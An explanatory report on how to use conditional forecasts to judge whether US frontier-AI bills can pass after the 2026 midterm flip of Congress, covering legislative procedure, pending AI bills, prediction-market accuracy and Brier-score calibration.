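# Using conditional forecasts to judge when AI legislation can pass

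## How a bill becomes law and what a forecast of it measures

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. People who work on AI policy in the United States use such estimates to plan around elections, because control of Congress can change every two years. They usually ask whether a particular AI bill can pass, and by when, if the other party wins control of a chamber. A group that expects a friendlier Congress in January may turn down a weak compromise in the autumn, and if its forecast is wrong, it ends up with no legislation at all.

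A flip changes only some of the steps between a draft and a law, so this report explains the procedure before the probabilities.

### The path through Congress

Congress consists of a House of Representatives with 435 members and a Senate with 100. A member of either chamber introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Most bills never leave committee. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and a vote.

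A bill that clears committee still needs a vote by the full House, and House leaders control the floor schedule. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that as of 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and the House had voted on none of them. Passing a bill on the House floor takes a simple majority, which is 218 votes if every member votes.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where senators can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) and ending debate takes 60 votes on a motion called cloture. The final vote requires only a simple majority, but a contested bill rarely reaches it without those 60 votes. Both chambers must then agree on identical text.

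The president can sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it dies. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate at full attendance.

Budget reconciliation avoids the 60-vote hurdle. It limits Senate debate on a bill about spending, taxes or debt, so a simple majority is enough to pass it. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy purpose, and setting the objection aside takes 60 votes.

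The Byrd rule has already affected AI legislation. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Transformer's newsletter report *The moratorium fight continues* (June 2025) says the Senate Commerce Committee feared that the moratorium would break the Byrd rule, so it rewrote it as a condition for states that wanted funds from a federal broadband programme. On 1 July 2025, when Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. A licensing system for AI models would also face difficulty under the Byrd rule, since its purpose has little to do with the budget.

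The other shortcut is to attach a proposal to a bill that Congress can hardly avoid passing, such as the annual defence authorisation or the bills that fund the government. These packages need 60 Senate votes like any other bill, but few senators want to be the ones who block them, and the president must sign or veto the whole package. Party leaders and committee chairs negotiate what goes in, often late and in private. An AI provision can become law this way even if the bill that first contained it never got a vote.

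### The calendar

Each Congress lasts two years. The present one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and starts over in committee.

Between the November election and that date, the old Congress still sits, including members who have just lost their seats. This "lame duck" session can produce laws quickly. On 1 December 2026 the House agreed to the Senate's version of H.R. 2347, a bipartisan bill on permits for energy projects. The accompanying statement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy* (2026), described a compromise that the committee's chairman called "not perfect". Two days later President Trump signed a permitting law, apparently the same bill, which drew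 support from both parties and objections from many Democrats, according to News From The States' *Trump signs measure to speed federal environmental reviews* (2026). So a forecaster who assumes that nothing can happen between an election and January will sometimes be wrong. Bills that pass in those weeks have usually been negotiated beforehand.

### What a flip changes

| Step | What it takes | What a flip changes |
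|---|---|---|
| Committee | The chair's decision, then a majority vote | The new majority takes the chairs and most of the seats |
| House floor | A place on the schedule, then a simple majority | New leaders set the schedule and begin with most of the votes |
| Ending Senate debate | 60 votes | The threshold stays; the number of votes the majority must find elsewhere changes |
| Budget reconciliation | A simple majority, within the Byrd rule | The new majority can start it; the limits on content stay |
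| Must-pass package | A deal among leaders, 60 Senate votes, a signature | The new majority bargains from a stronger position |
| President's signature | One person's consent | Nothing, in a midterm year |
| Veto override | Two-thirds of each chamber | Nothing, unless the gain is enormous |
| Expiry | Unfinished bills die on 3 January of each odd year | Nothing |

A flip in a chamber's majority therefore has most of its effect early in the process, by changing which bills get attention. It also changes oversight, because the majority decides whom to investigate and subpoena. Hearings can build support for a bill long before a vote.

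The 60-vote threshold in the filibuster row is a Senate practice, not part of the Constitution. A determined majority can change it by majority vote, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. If the Senate flips, the new majority would have that option, but it would gain little by using it while the other party holds the presidency, because the president could still veto its bills.

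### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, giving them full control for the first time since 2023 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). As of the next day, they had flipped seven Republican-held Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 House seats (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). Market prices had implied that this result was likely. The new majorities take over when Congress convenes at noon on 3 January (EconoTimes, *Democrats Will Hold Majorities in Both Chambers of Congress*, 2026). Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029.

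With 54 senators, Democrats need six Republicans to end debate on a contested AI bill. To override a Trump veto, they need 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican House members. Winning both chambers makes a bipartisan AI bill easier to bring to a vote, but it doesn't let Democrats enact a partisan one.

Trump's position therefore matters as much to a forecast as the seat count, and the evidence on it is mixed. In June, the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Six months later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, wrote that a Senate bill requiring approval before an advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also reported that a White House task force had told frontier developers,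 the companies that build the most advanced models, to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A forecast that still relies on the June position is out of date, but the later evidence doesn't establish that Trump would sign a bill, because an administration can prefer its own arrangements to a statute that binds it.

The three leading federal proposals on frontier AI have not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws.

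- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions of their models against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

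All three bills come near the end of the 119th Congress, so unless one moves at exceptional speed, its sponsor will have to introduce it again in January. Sponsors who publish this late are mostly preparing for the next Congress. Schiff introduced his bill one month before the current Congress expires, according to the news release that Targeted News Service carried that day. Trahan published a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, with the full text still to follow, according to the release that Targeted News Service distributed.

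Other AI bills have got further. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list as of 3 August, includes only one enacted bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing non-consensual sexual images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate in January 2026 but not the House. The KIDS Act, a package with rules for chatbots that minors use, had passed the House in June but not the Senate. All three bills address harms to identifiable people, often children, and none regulates the development of the most capable models.

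### Which event the forecast is about

The answer to "Will Congress pass an AI bill?" depends on which bills count as AI bills. None of Saxena's eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. But the House had already passed the KIDS Act, which includes chatbot rules, and the day before it had passed a bill on how utilities charge data centres for power. Someone who counts either as an AI bill would say the House had already passed one.

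On a prediction market, the settlement rules decide such cases by defining which outcome counts as yes and by what date. The FRONTIER Act shows how much can depend on these rules. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version, H.R. 9925, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July summary, 2026).

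The November revision keeps the name but drops the preemption. It has also lost its Republican co-lead, Obernolte, for now. Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan was still talking with him but that he was not formally on the new bill. "The FRONTIER Act" therefore refers to two proposals with different supporters and probably different chances of passing.

A contract on whether H.R. 9925 becomes law settles as no if the bill dies on 3 January, even if Congress enacts nearly the same text in March under a new number. It also settles as no if negotiators copy the audit requirements into a defence bill that becomes law. A contract on "a federal law that requires audits of frontier AI developers" would settle as yes in both cases. Strategists usually care whether the policy becomes law, but contracts often cover only one numbered bill, and the two probabilities can be far apart.

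A company can learn very little about when it must comply from a forecast that a bill will be enacted by some date. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act draft, for example, would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill at the end of June 2027, they would start at the end of December 2028, days before the next Congress expires and weeks before his term ends.

### Where the numbers come from

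Forecasts of elections and bills come from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and statistical models. On real-money prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders staked more than $1.48 billion on the November elections, and Kalshi's election volume for the whole cycle passed $2.5 billion, up from $1.3 billion in the 2024 cycle, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Play-money markets work the same way, but users trade in a currency that the site issues, such as Manifold's mana. Instead of running a market, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect probability estimates from people who stake reputation, points or prizes, and combine the estimates into one figure. To build a statistical model, a researcher fits a formula to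 past cases and applies it to the present one. Election models use polls and earlier results, while models for bills use details such as the sponsor's party and the number of cosponsors.

A market's price is the cost in cents of a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and people commonly read it as a percentage chance. If a contract on a bill costs 7 cents and a trader believes the bill has a 10% chance, each contract is worth 10 cents to her on average, so she buys. Purchases like hers push the price up until buyers and sellers balance. In April, Kalshi traders put a 55% probability on a "blue tsunami", a phrase that has a definite meaning only under the settlement rules. Reuters also noted critics' objection that speculation, concentrated bets and a shortage of trading can distort such odds. The shortage of trading matters most for bills, because a single small trade can move the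 price in a thin market, one with little money or few traders.

### Scoring a forecast

One outcome almost never shows that a probability was wrong, since a bill with a 7% chance will sometimes pass. Evaluators therefore look at many forecasts at once, starting with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 7% to a hundred bills and about seven become law, she is well calibrated at that probability.

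The usual summary measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It takes the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

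Suppose one of ten AI bills becomes law. Ann gives every bill a 10% chance of passing, so her Brier score is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. Ben gives 60% to the bill that passes and 5% to each of the others, so his score is (0.4² + 9 × 0.05²) / 10, or about 0.018. Carl gives every bill 0% and scores 0.10.

Ann's calibration is perfect: she said 10%, and one in ten passed. Yet her forecasts are useless to anyone who has to choose which bill to work on, because they are all the same. Ben's calibration on these ten bills is worse than hers, since his 60% group passed every time and his 5% group never did. He still scores far better, because he could tell the likely bill from the unlikely ones. The Brier score mixes the two abilities, and it splits exactly into parts:

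$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} - \text{discrimination} + \text{base-rate variance}$$

The last term depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ann has zero error and zero discrimination, so her score is 0.09. Ben's discrimination of 0.09 cancels the last term, so his score is his error, about 0.018.

Carl knows nothing about any bill and gave no chance to the one that passed, yet his Brier score is only slightly worse than Ann's, because a low score is easy to get when nearly every bill fails. His score is a useful comparison when someone advertises accuracy on legislation.

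### Writing the condition down

The strategist's question has a standard notation:

$$P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip})$$

The vertical bar stands for "given that". Read aloud, the expression is "the probability that the bill becomes law, given that the chamber changes hands". Its definition is a ratio:

$$P(\text{bill} \mid \text{flip}) = \frac{P(\text{bill and flip})}{P(\text{flip})}$$

Suppose that before an election a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a flip and a 6% chance that a flip happens and the bill becomes law. Then P(bill | flip) is 6 / 80, or 7.5%. Suppose she also gives a 1% chance that the bill becomes law without a flip. The chance of no flip is 20%, so P(bill | no flip) is 1 / 20, or 5%. Her overall probability that the bill becomes law is 6% + 1% = 7%.

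The 6% joint probability and the 7.5% conditional probability are easy to confuse, and confusing them causes a larger error when the flip is less likely. If the flip had a 20% chance and the conditional probability were still 7.5%, the joint probability would be only 1.5%.

The forecaster also has to define the terms in the notation. "Flip" may mean the House, the Senate or both. "Bill" needs settlement rules and a deadline, and the natural deadline for a question about the incoming Congress is 3 January 2029. Each estimate applies as of the day she made it.

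Both chambers flipped in the election of 3 November 2026, so any estimate of P(bill | flip) published before then can be compared with what happens by the forecast's deadline. Estimates of what a Republican Congress would have done will never have an outcome to be compared with.

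## How well markets and models forecast who controls Congress

The chance of a flip is the denominator in P(bill | flip), so any error in it changes the result. Suppose a joint contract, which pays only if the chamber flips and the bill becomes law, costs 6 cents. The bill's conditional probability is 7.6% if a contract on the flip alone costs 79 cents, and 12% if that contract costs 50 cents. Just before the 2026 midterms, professional forecasters' probabilities of a Senate flip differed by as much as those two prices.

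### The final forecasts in 2026

Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, collected the final probabilities of Democratic control from the main forecasters and the two largest prediction markets. Morris's site FiftyPlusOne and Nate Silver's newsletter Silver Bulletin both run statistical models that rely heavily on polls.

| Forecaster | House, final | House, average from late May | Senate, final | Senate, average from late May |
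|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 89% | 79% | 57% |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | – | 82% | – |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 87% | 76% | 52% |
| Kalshi | 94% | 84% | 75.5% | 51% |
| The Economist | 92–93% | – | about 50% | – |

Democrats won both chambers. Every forecaster in the table favoured them in the House, where Decision Desk HQ was the least sure at 84%, and all but The Economist favoured them in the Senate. Brier scores calculated from the forecast percentages range from 0.0003 (FiftyPlusOne) to 0.026 (Decision Desk HQ) for the House, and Morris concedes that very small differences in modelling could have put any of these outlets first. The Senate scores are further apart: 0.032 for Silver Bulletin, 0.043 for FiftyPlusOne, 0.056 for Polymarket, 0.060 for Kalshi, and between 0.13 and 0.23 for Decision Desk HQ, VoteHub and The Economist.

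Morris was evaluating his own forecast, and he has a financial interest in its looking accurate because FiftyPlusOne sells its polling averages and forecasts to campaigns and financial firms. This was also FiftyPlusOne's first election, so there is no earlier record to compare with this good result.

### Months before the vote

A strategist deciding in July whether to accept a compromise doesn't yet have November's prices. The averages in the table are closer to what she would have seen, and for the Senate they are near 50%. Earlier, after a December 2025 special election in Tennessee's 7th congressional district, Kalshi's newsletter put Republicans at 68% to hold the Senate. That price may have been reasonable with eleven months to go, but a lobbying plan based on it would have assumed the wrong majority.

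Much of the movement came at the end. The market price of a Democratic Senate rose from 65% to 76% in the week to 2 November, according to *Prediction market odds* (2026), a running table kept by the trade site DeFi Rate.

A New York Times statistical comparison after the election found that, for most of the race, prediction markets did no better than forecasts built on polls and other indicators. The markets did better near Election Day because the forecasts and polls had gone stale (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (Morris, 2026) reports that FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate over the whole cycle. Morris adds that the Times scored individual races but not control of the chambers. On control, his model and Silver's were still ahead of both markets on the last day.

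Markets' late advantage in single races may arise because traders can react within minutes to a scandal or to early-vote counts, while a poll-based model has to wait for new polls. In *Prediction markets vs. polls*, Williams (2026) also found that markets mostly beat late polls at picking the winners of several key races.

For the rest of the campaign, traders and modellers were probably using the same polls. In September, Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that markets did not seem to add much to polling and gave Democrats perhaps slightly lower odds than Silver's model did. If traders mostly follow the polls, a market and a model that both give an 80% chance are little more than one piece of evidence.

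### What "98% correct" measures

After the election, Kalshi and Polymarket each reported that market favourites had won 98% of races. Most of those races were never in doubt. R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026) counts roughly 270 House members who won by more than 15 percentage points and about 70 who won by 5 or less. The companies' tallies included districts with margins above 50 points. Someone who tossed a coin for the 70 closest House seats and called the other 365 or so correctly would expect to get 92% right.

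The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, separated easy races from hard ones by whether anyone had published a poll, since sponsors mostly pay for polls where the result is uncertain. According to R Street, Kalshi's favourite won 99% of the 344 races without polls and 89% of the 210 races with them, which means about 3 upsets in the first group and 23 in the second. The combined rate is about 95%, below the advertised 98%, so the two figures must cover different races or use prices from different moments.

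Even the 89% is hard to interpret, because counting correct calls ignores the probabilities. A favourite priced at 51 cents counts the same as one at 99 cents. In a well-calibrated market, favourites win about as often as their average price implies. If the favourites in those 210 races averaged 89 cents, their win rate matched their prices. If they averaged 80 cents, the prices were too low, and if they averaged 95 cents, the prices were too high.

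Kalshi said that its favourites in US elections since 2024 won about nine times in ten, even when measured three months out, and that outcomes priced near 70% happened about 70% of the time. Breen, in *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub*, points out that the company released neither the data nor a detailed method. Breen also cites better evidence from outside the company. A Washington Post analysis of hundreds of 2026 primaries found that candidates priced between 70% and 80% won 75% of the time.

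### The upsets of 2026

In August, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, but David Crowley beat her by less than half a percentage point. Polymarket deleted a post that had put her at 96%, and Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara answered critics with "5% is not 0%" (Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). Two earlier favourites with lower odds had also lost. Traders gave Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and he finished third. They gave Representative Thomas Massie similar odds in his Kentucky primary, which he lost.

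The polls in Wisconsin were just as wrong. Every recent one had Hong at least 20 points ahead, according to Talking Points Memo's *'Prediction' Markets Get Trounced in Hong's Defeat* (2026). Traders who believed the polls priced her chances accordingly, so the market repeated the polls' error.

In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat from Republican Darline Graham Nordone, and Reuters singled out the race as a notable miss for the markets. DeFi Rate had described the Republican as a heavy favourite after her party's runoff and expected little trading on the contest. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that long shots in Brazil and Serbia beat candidates priced as high as 90%. According to the same report, traders also appeared to have misjudged who would be Israel's next prime minister, and they still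 disagreed three days after the polls closed. The choice of a prime minister is closer to legislation than the other contests are, because it depends on bargaining after the vote.

Lopes Lara's reply is correct but doesn't settle whether the market is well calibrated. Even a well-calibrated market has upsets, so a journalist who writes only about those will make it look foolish, while a company that averages in hundreds of safe seats will make a mediocre market look excellent. A fair test needs the results of every contest in which the favourite stood at 90% or more, and neither side supplied them. After Wisconsin, Silver said of markets that people should "stop treating them as magic" and that they are no substitute for polls.

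### How markets did in 2024

The exchanges made their reputation in the 2024 presidential election. Kalshi's founder said afterwards that "prediction markets were spot on" while polls were overwhelmingly inaccurate (Semafor). But the markets had favored Donald Trump only modestly. Kalshi had him at 57% on the morning of the vote, according to Fortune (2024), and his contract on PredictIt, a smaller exchange, had cost 54 cents the day before.

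*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. For each day Kalshi's contract traded between 7 October and 5 November 2024, Crane and Strumpf computed a Brier score for each forecaster's probability, then averaged each forecaster's daily scores.

| Contests in 2024 | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's Brier score | Best poll-based model |
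|---|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.241 (Silver Bulletin) |
| Presidential race in 56 states and districts | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.046 (The Economist) |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 (FiveThirtyEight) |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 (FiveThirtyEight) |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 (FiveThirtyEight) |

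Polymarket did slightly better than Kalshi in the presidential race, scoring 0.166 nationally, and the two tied in the Senate races. In each of the seven battleground states, Kalshi beat both models that published state forecasts.

The large national gap in scores comes from a small difference in forecasts. A forecaster who gives 57% every day to an event that happens scores 0.43², or 0.185, while one who gives 50% scores 0.25. The markets beat the models because they gave Trump a 57 to 60% chance, while the models gave him 50 or 51%. If Kamala Harris had won, the same 57% would have scored 0.325, and every model would have beaten every large market.

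Crane and Strumpf also tested whether a trader could profit by buying one contract each day on whichever side the market priced below a model's forecast. In the national race, that trader lost between 92 and 100 cents of every dollar staked. This is the same evidence as the Brier score, because the trader bought Harris nearly every day and all of those contracts lost on a single election result.

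In the House races, however, FiveThirtyEight did better than Kalshi. Kalshi opened its 24 district contracts only six days before the election, and its prices beat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in just four districts. The hypothetical trader who followed FiveThirtyEight made 58 cents on the dollar. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to low trading volume, which gives traders little reason to do research, but they admit that the sample is too small to tell whether low volume or bad luck was the cause.

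Control of a chamber matters most for AI legislation, and in 2024 the markets gave little indication of who would win the House. Kalshi's Brier score of 0.264 corresponds to a Republican chance of about 49%, and FiveThirtyEight's 0.233 to about 52%. Campbell's *Polymarket Prediction Post-mortem* records that on Election Day Polymarket had the House at 50/50 and gave Democrats a 17.5% chance of winning the Senate. Republicans won both chambers.

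Some praise for the markets comes from comparing them with polls, which is an easier test than comparing them with models. *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?* (Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues, 2025) found Polymarket superior to polling in the 2024 presidential race, especially in swing states. But polls measure how people intend to vote, and models turn that into a probability of winning.

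### One election is close to one observation

In 2026, 435 House seats and about a third of the Senate were up for election, but the races moved together, so they don't amount to hundreds of separate tests of a forecast. If polls understate Democrats in Ohio, they probably understate them in Texas too, for the same reasons. A forecaster who leans slightly too far toward one party will look very accurate in dozens of races at once if that party does well.

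A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this costs. If *n* races have errors with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, they carry about as much information on a forecaster's average error as this many independent races:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

The 70 or so close House seats provide as much information as fewer than five independent races if the correlation between them is 0.2, and about two if it is 0.5. Adding more seats barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent races can never exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation.

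Control of a chamber is decided only once per election, so there are even fewer outcomes to test forecasts against. Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of control beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to Election Day. Those days are not 95 independent tests, because Democrats won and FiftyPlusOne gave them a higher chance than Kalshi did every day.

Ranking forecasters after one November gives almost no information about which will be best in 2028. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 79% chance of winning the Senate, and Polymarket gave them 76%. If 79% was the true chance, the expected difference in Brier score is 0.03², or 0.0009 per election. Chance variation is much larger, so the same contest would have to run about 3,000 times for the gap to reach two standard errors. Distinguishing 79% from The Economist's 50% by the same standard would take about 32 elections,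 or more than sixty years.

In 2024 the two exchanges gave the Republican a higher chance of winning than Silver Bulletin's model did, and the Republican won. In 2026 they gave Republicans about a 24% chance of keeping the Senate, compared with the model's 18%, and Republicans lost it. These two elections are consistent with either a small lasting tilt towards Republicans in the markets or no tilt. A longer record favours no tilt. Crane and Strumpf cite a study by the economist Eric Zitzewitz of market returns from 1880 to 2025, which found no sign that traders overpriced left-leaning or right-leaning candidates.

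### Whether traders have to resemble voters

The usual objection to political markets is that the wrong people trade on them. After the 2024 election, Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the bettors "mostly young males" who could never be a valid sample of likely voters. Crane and Strumpf confirmed that description of the traders using Kalshi's records, finding that 86% of its election traders in 2024 were men and about half were under 30.

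Their reply is that a price is not a survey. They model it as an average of traders' beliefs weighted by the money each one commits. The error in the price is then

$$\text{price error} = \sum_i w_i\,(b_i - p)$$

where *b*ᵢ is trader *i*'s own estimate of the probability, *p* is the true probability, and *w*ᵢ is her share of all the money committed. Nothing in the formula requires traders to look like voters. Their politics distorts the price only if two things hold at once: the money comes disproportionately from one side, and the people with the money let their politics shape their forecasts.

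The first condition held, but the skew was toward Democratic areas, the opposite of what critics feared. Weighted by money, Kalshi's traders lived in zip codes that voted 28% Republican, compared with 49% for the population as a whole. If they had bet according to their neighbourhoods' politics, Harris would have been overpriced.

Only casual traders' bets tracked the politics of where they lived. Among people with ten trades or fewer, those in a zip code 10 points more Republican put about 5 points more of their money on Republicans. Among those with more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the volume, the relationship disappeared once traders were weighted by money. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents for every dollar they traded. The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades each accounted for 79% of the volume and earned a small profit.

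PredictIt capped each person's stake at $850 per contract, which kept large profit-seekers out. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36% of theirs on him. In 2024 its prices scored 0.219, worse than the uncapped markets but better than the models.

This argument has gaps. A zip code is only a rough guide to one person's politics. Most of the heavy volume came from traders who hold both sides of a contract to profit from small price differences, so they don't need an opinion about the winner. Among heavy traders who bet in one direction, the share of money bet on Republicans was still about 20 percentage points higher in strongly Republican zip codes than in strongly Democratic ones. This group did very well in 2024, but Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that one outcome isn't enough to tell skill from luck.

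Kalshi supplied the trading records and has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Those records are private, so outsiders can't easily check the findings about who traded, but they can check the accuracy scores, which are based on prices and published forecasts. Some of the accuracy results are unfavorable to Kalshi, including Polymarket's lead and the results for House districts. Few people in this argument are neutral. Silver, who complained in 2024 that market prices ran on "vibe and chatter", was a paid adviser to Polymarket at the time.

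### Thin markets and attempts to move the price

If profit-seeking traders keep prices accurate, they need enough money at stake to make the effort worthwhile. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Radde, 2026), put combined trading on the two platforms at $2.7 billion for the 2026 elections, including $1.87 billion on Congress. Trading on the 2024 elections reached $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidency and only $379 million on Congress. Trading on Congress grew about fivefold in two years, but the 2028 presidential race had already drawn $3.1 billion, more than all the 2026 contests combined.

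Most of that money went to a small number of races. *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), by the advocacy group Anti-Corruption Data Collective, covers 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional elections, with data up to 10 August. It reports that 95% of Kalshi's volume was in 50 of the 470 seats, and that 87% of markets had less than $10,000 in them. Where those small markets had open orders, a $100 bet would have moved the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of cases.

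On Polymarket, where transactions are public, 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the volume. Ten wallets accounted for 17% and had placed bets on 426 of the 470 seats. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may be behind these figures. The same group, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, complains in its press release *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that only ten markets had reached 1,000 participants, roughly the size of a typical poll. That comparison doesn't work because, as Crane and Strumpf explain, a poll needs many respondents to represent voters, while a market can price well with a few informed traders. The $100 figure is more worrying because it means that a careless or dishonest trader can set the price alone.

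The August figures also predate most of the trading. In 2024, only 8% of the eventual volume had been traded by the same point. The group's dollar totals can't be compared directly with Pew's, because the group counts each trade once and leaves out some kinds of transaction. It puts congressional trading for the whole 2024 cycle at $92 million, about a quarter of Pew's figure.

The best-known large bet came in 2024, when one trader used several Polymarket accounts to build a position on Trump, reported at more than $30 million. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation was the likely cause of Polymarket's high Trump price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Over the final month before the election, Polymarket averaged 59.5% for Trump, 2.4 points above Kalshi. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap the position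 explains. The trader's influence could also have been larger than the gap, because traders watch other exchanges and a push on one can raise prices on the rest.

The fear for 2026 was that someone would deliberately lose money to distort market prices. Fortune (2026) described how wealthy partisans could bid up a candidate's odds to discourage the other side's voters or to impress donors. Ben Schiffrin of Better Markets warned that one big wager from an outsider could be enough to make a candidate look like the favourite. In a national market, an inflated price attracts traders who profit by selling at that price, so the manipulator has to keep losing money to them. In a House district market with a few thousand dollars in it, correcting the price might earn a trader $50, so the false price can last until someone thinks that is worth the effort.

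## How markets on bills have performed

Contracts on bills attract much less money than contracts on House seats, so their prices are easier to move and harder to test. Researchers have analysed hundreds of millions of trades in political contracts, but they group bills with elections and all other political events. Their results suggest that contracts on unlikely political events are usually overpriced. If a bill trades at 13 cents months before its deadline, its chance of becoming law is probably lower than 13%, and reasonable corrections put it between about 4% and 11%.

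### Political prices sit too close to 50%

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025, to test whether events happen as often as their prices imply. They roughly do in sports and crypto but not in politics, where Kalshi events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time. The average gap between price and frequency was 12 percentage points in politics and about 2 points or less in every other category.

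This pattern is compression, in which prices lie too close to 50%. Le measures it with a formula based on odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The logarithm of the odds is called the logit:

$$\text{logit}(P) = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here *p* is the price read as a probability, and *P* is how often such events happen. If the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1, prices are right on average. A slope above 1 means prices are compressed, or closer to 50% than the true probabilities. The intercept shifts all the probabilities towards yes or no.

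For political contracts on Kalshi more than a month before closing, the slope is 1.73. Applied to a bill at 13 cents, with the intercept left out, it works as follows:

1. The odds at 13 cents are 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.149, or about 1 to 7.
2. Raising them to the power 1.73 gives 0.037, or about 1 to 27.
3. Converting back to a probability gives 0.037 / 1.037, or 3.6%.

So the 13-cent price becomes about 4%.

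### How far to trust the correction

The result depends heavily on which slope goes into the formula, and Le reports several that could apply to a bill.

| Contracts | Slope | 13 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi politics, more than a month before closing | 1.73 | 3.6% |
| The same, using only contracts that traded at both long and short range | 1.63 | 4.3% |
| Kalshi politics, trades of a single contract, at any range | 1.19 | 9.4% |
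| Polymarket politics, more than a month before closing | 1.08 | 11.4% |

Polymarket's political prices were almost right long before the event but strongly compressed closer to it. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. Markets on bills consist mostly of small trades, so the lower slope may suit them better, though Le didn't find a reliable size effect on Polymarket.

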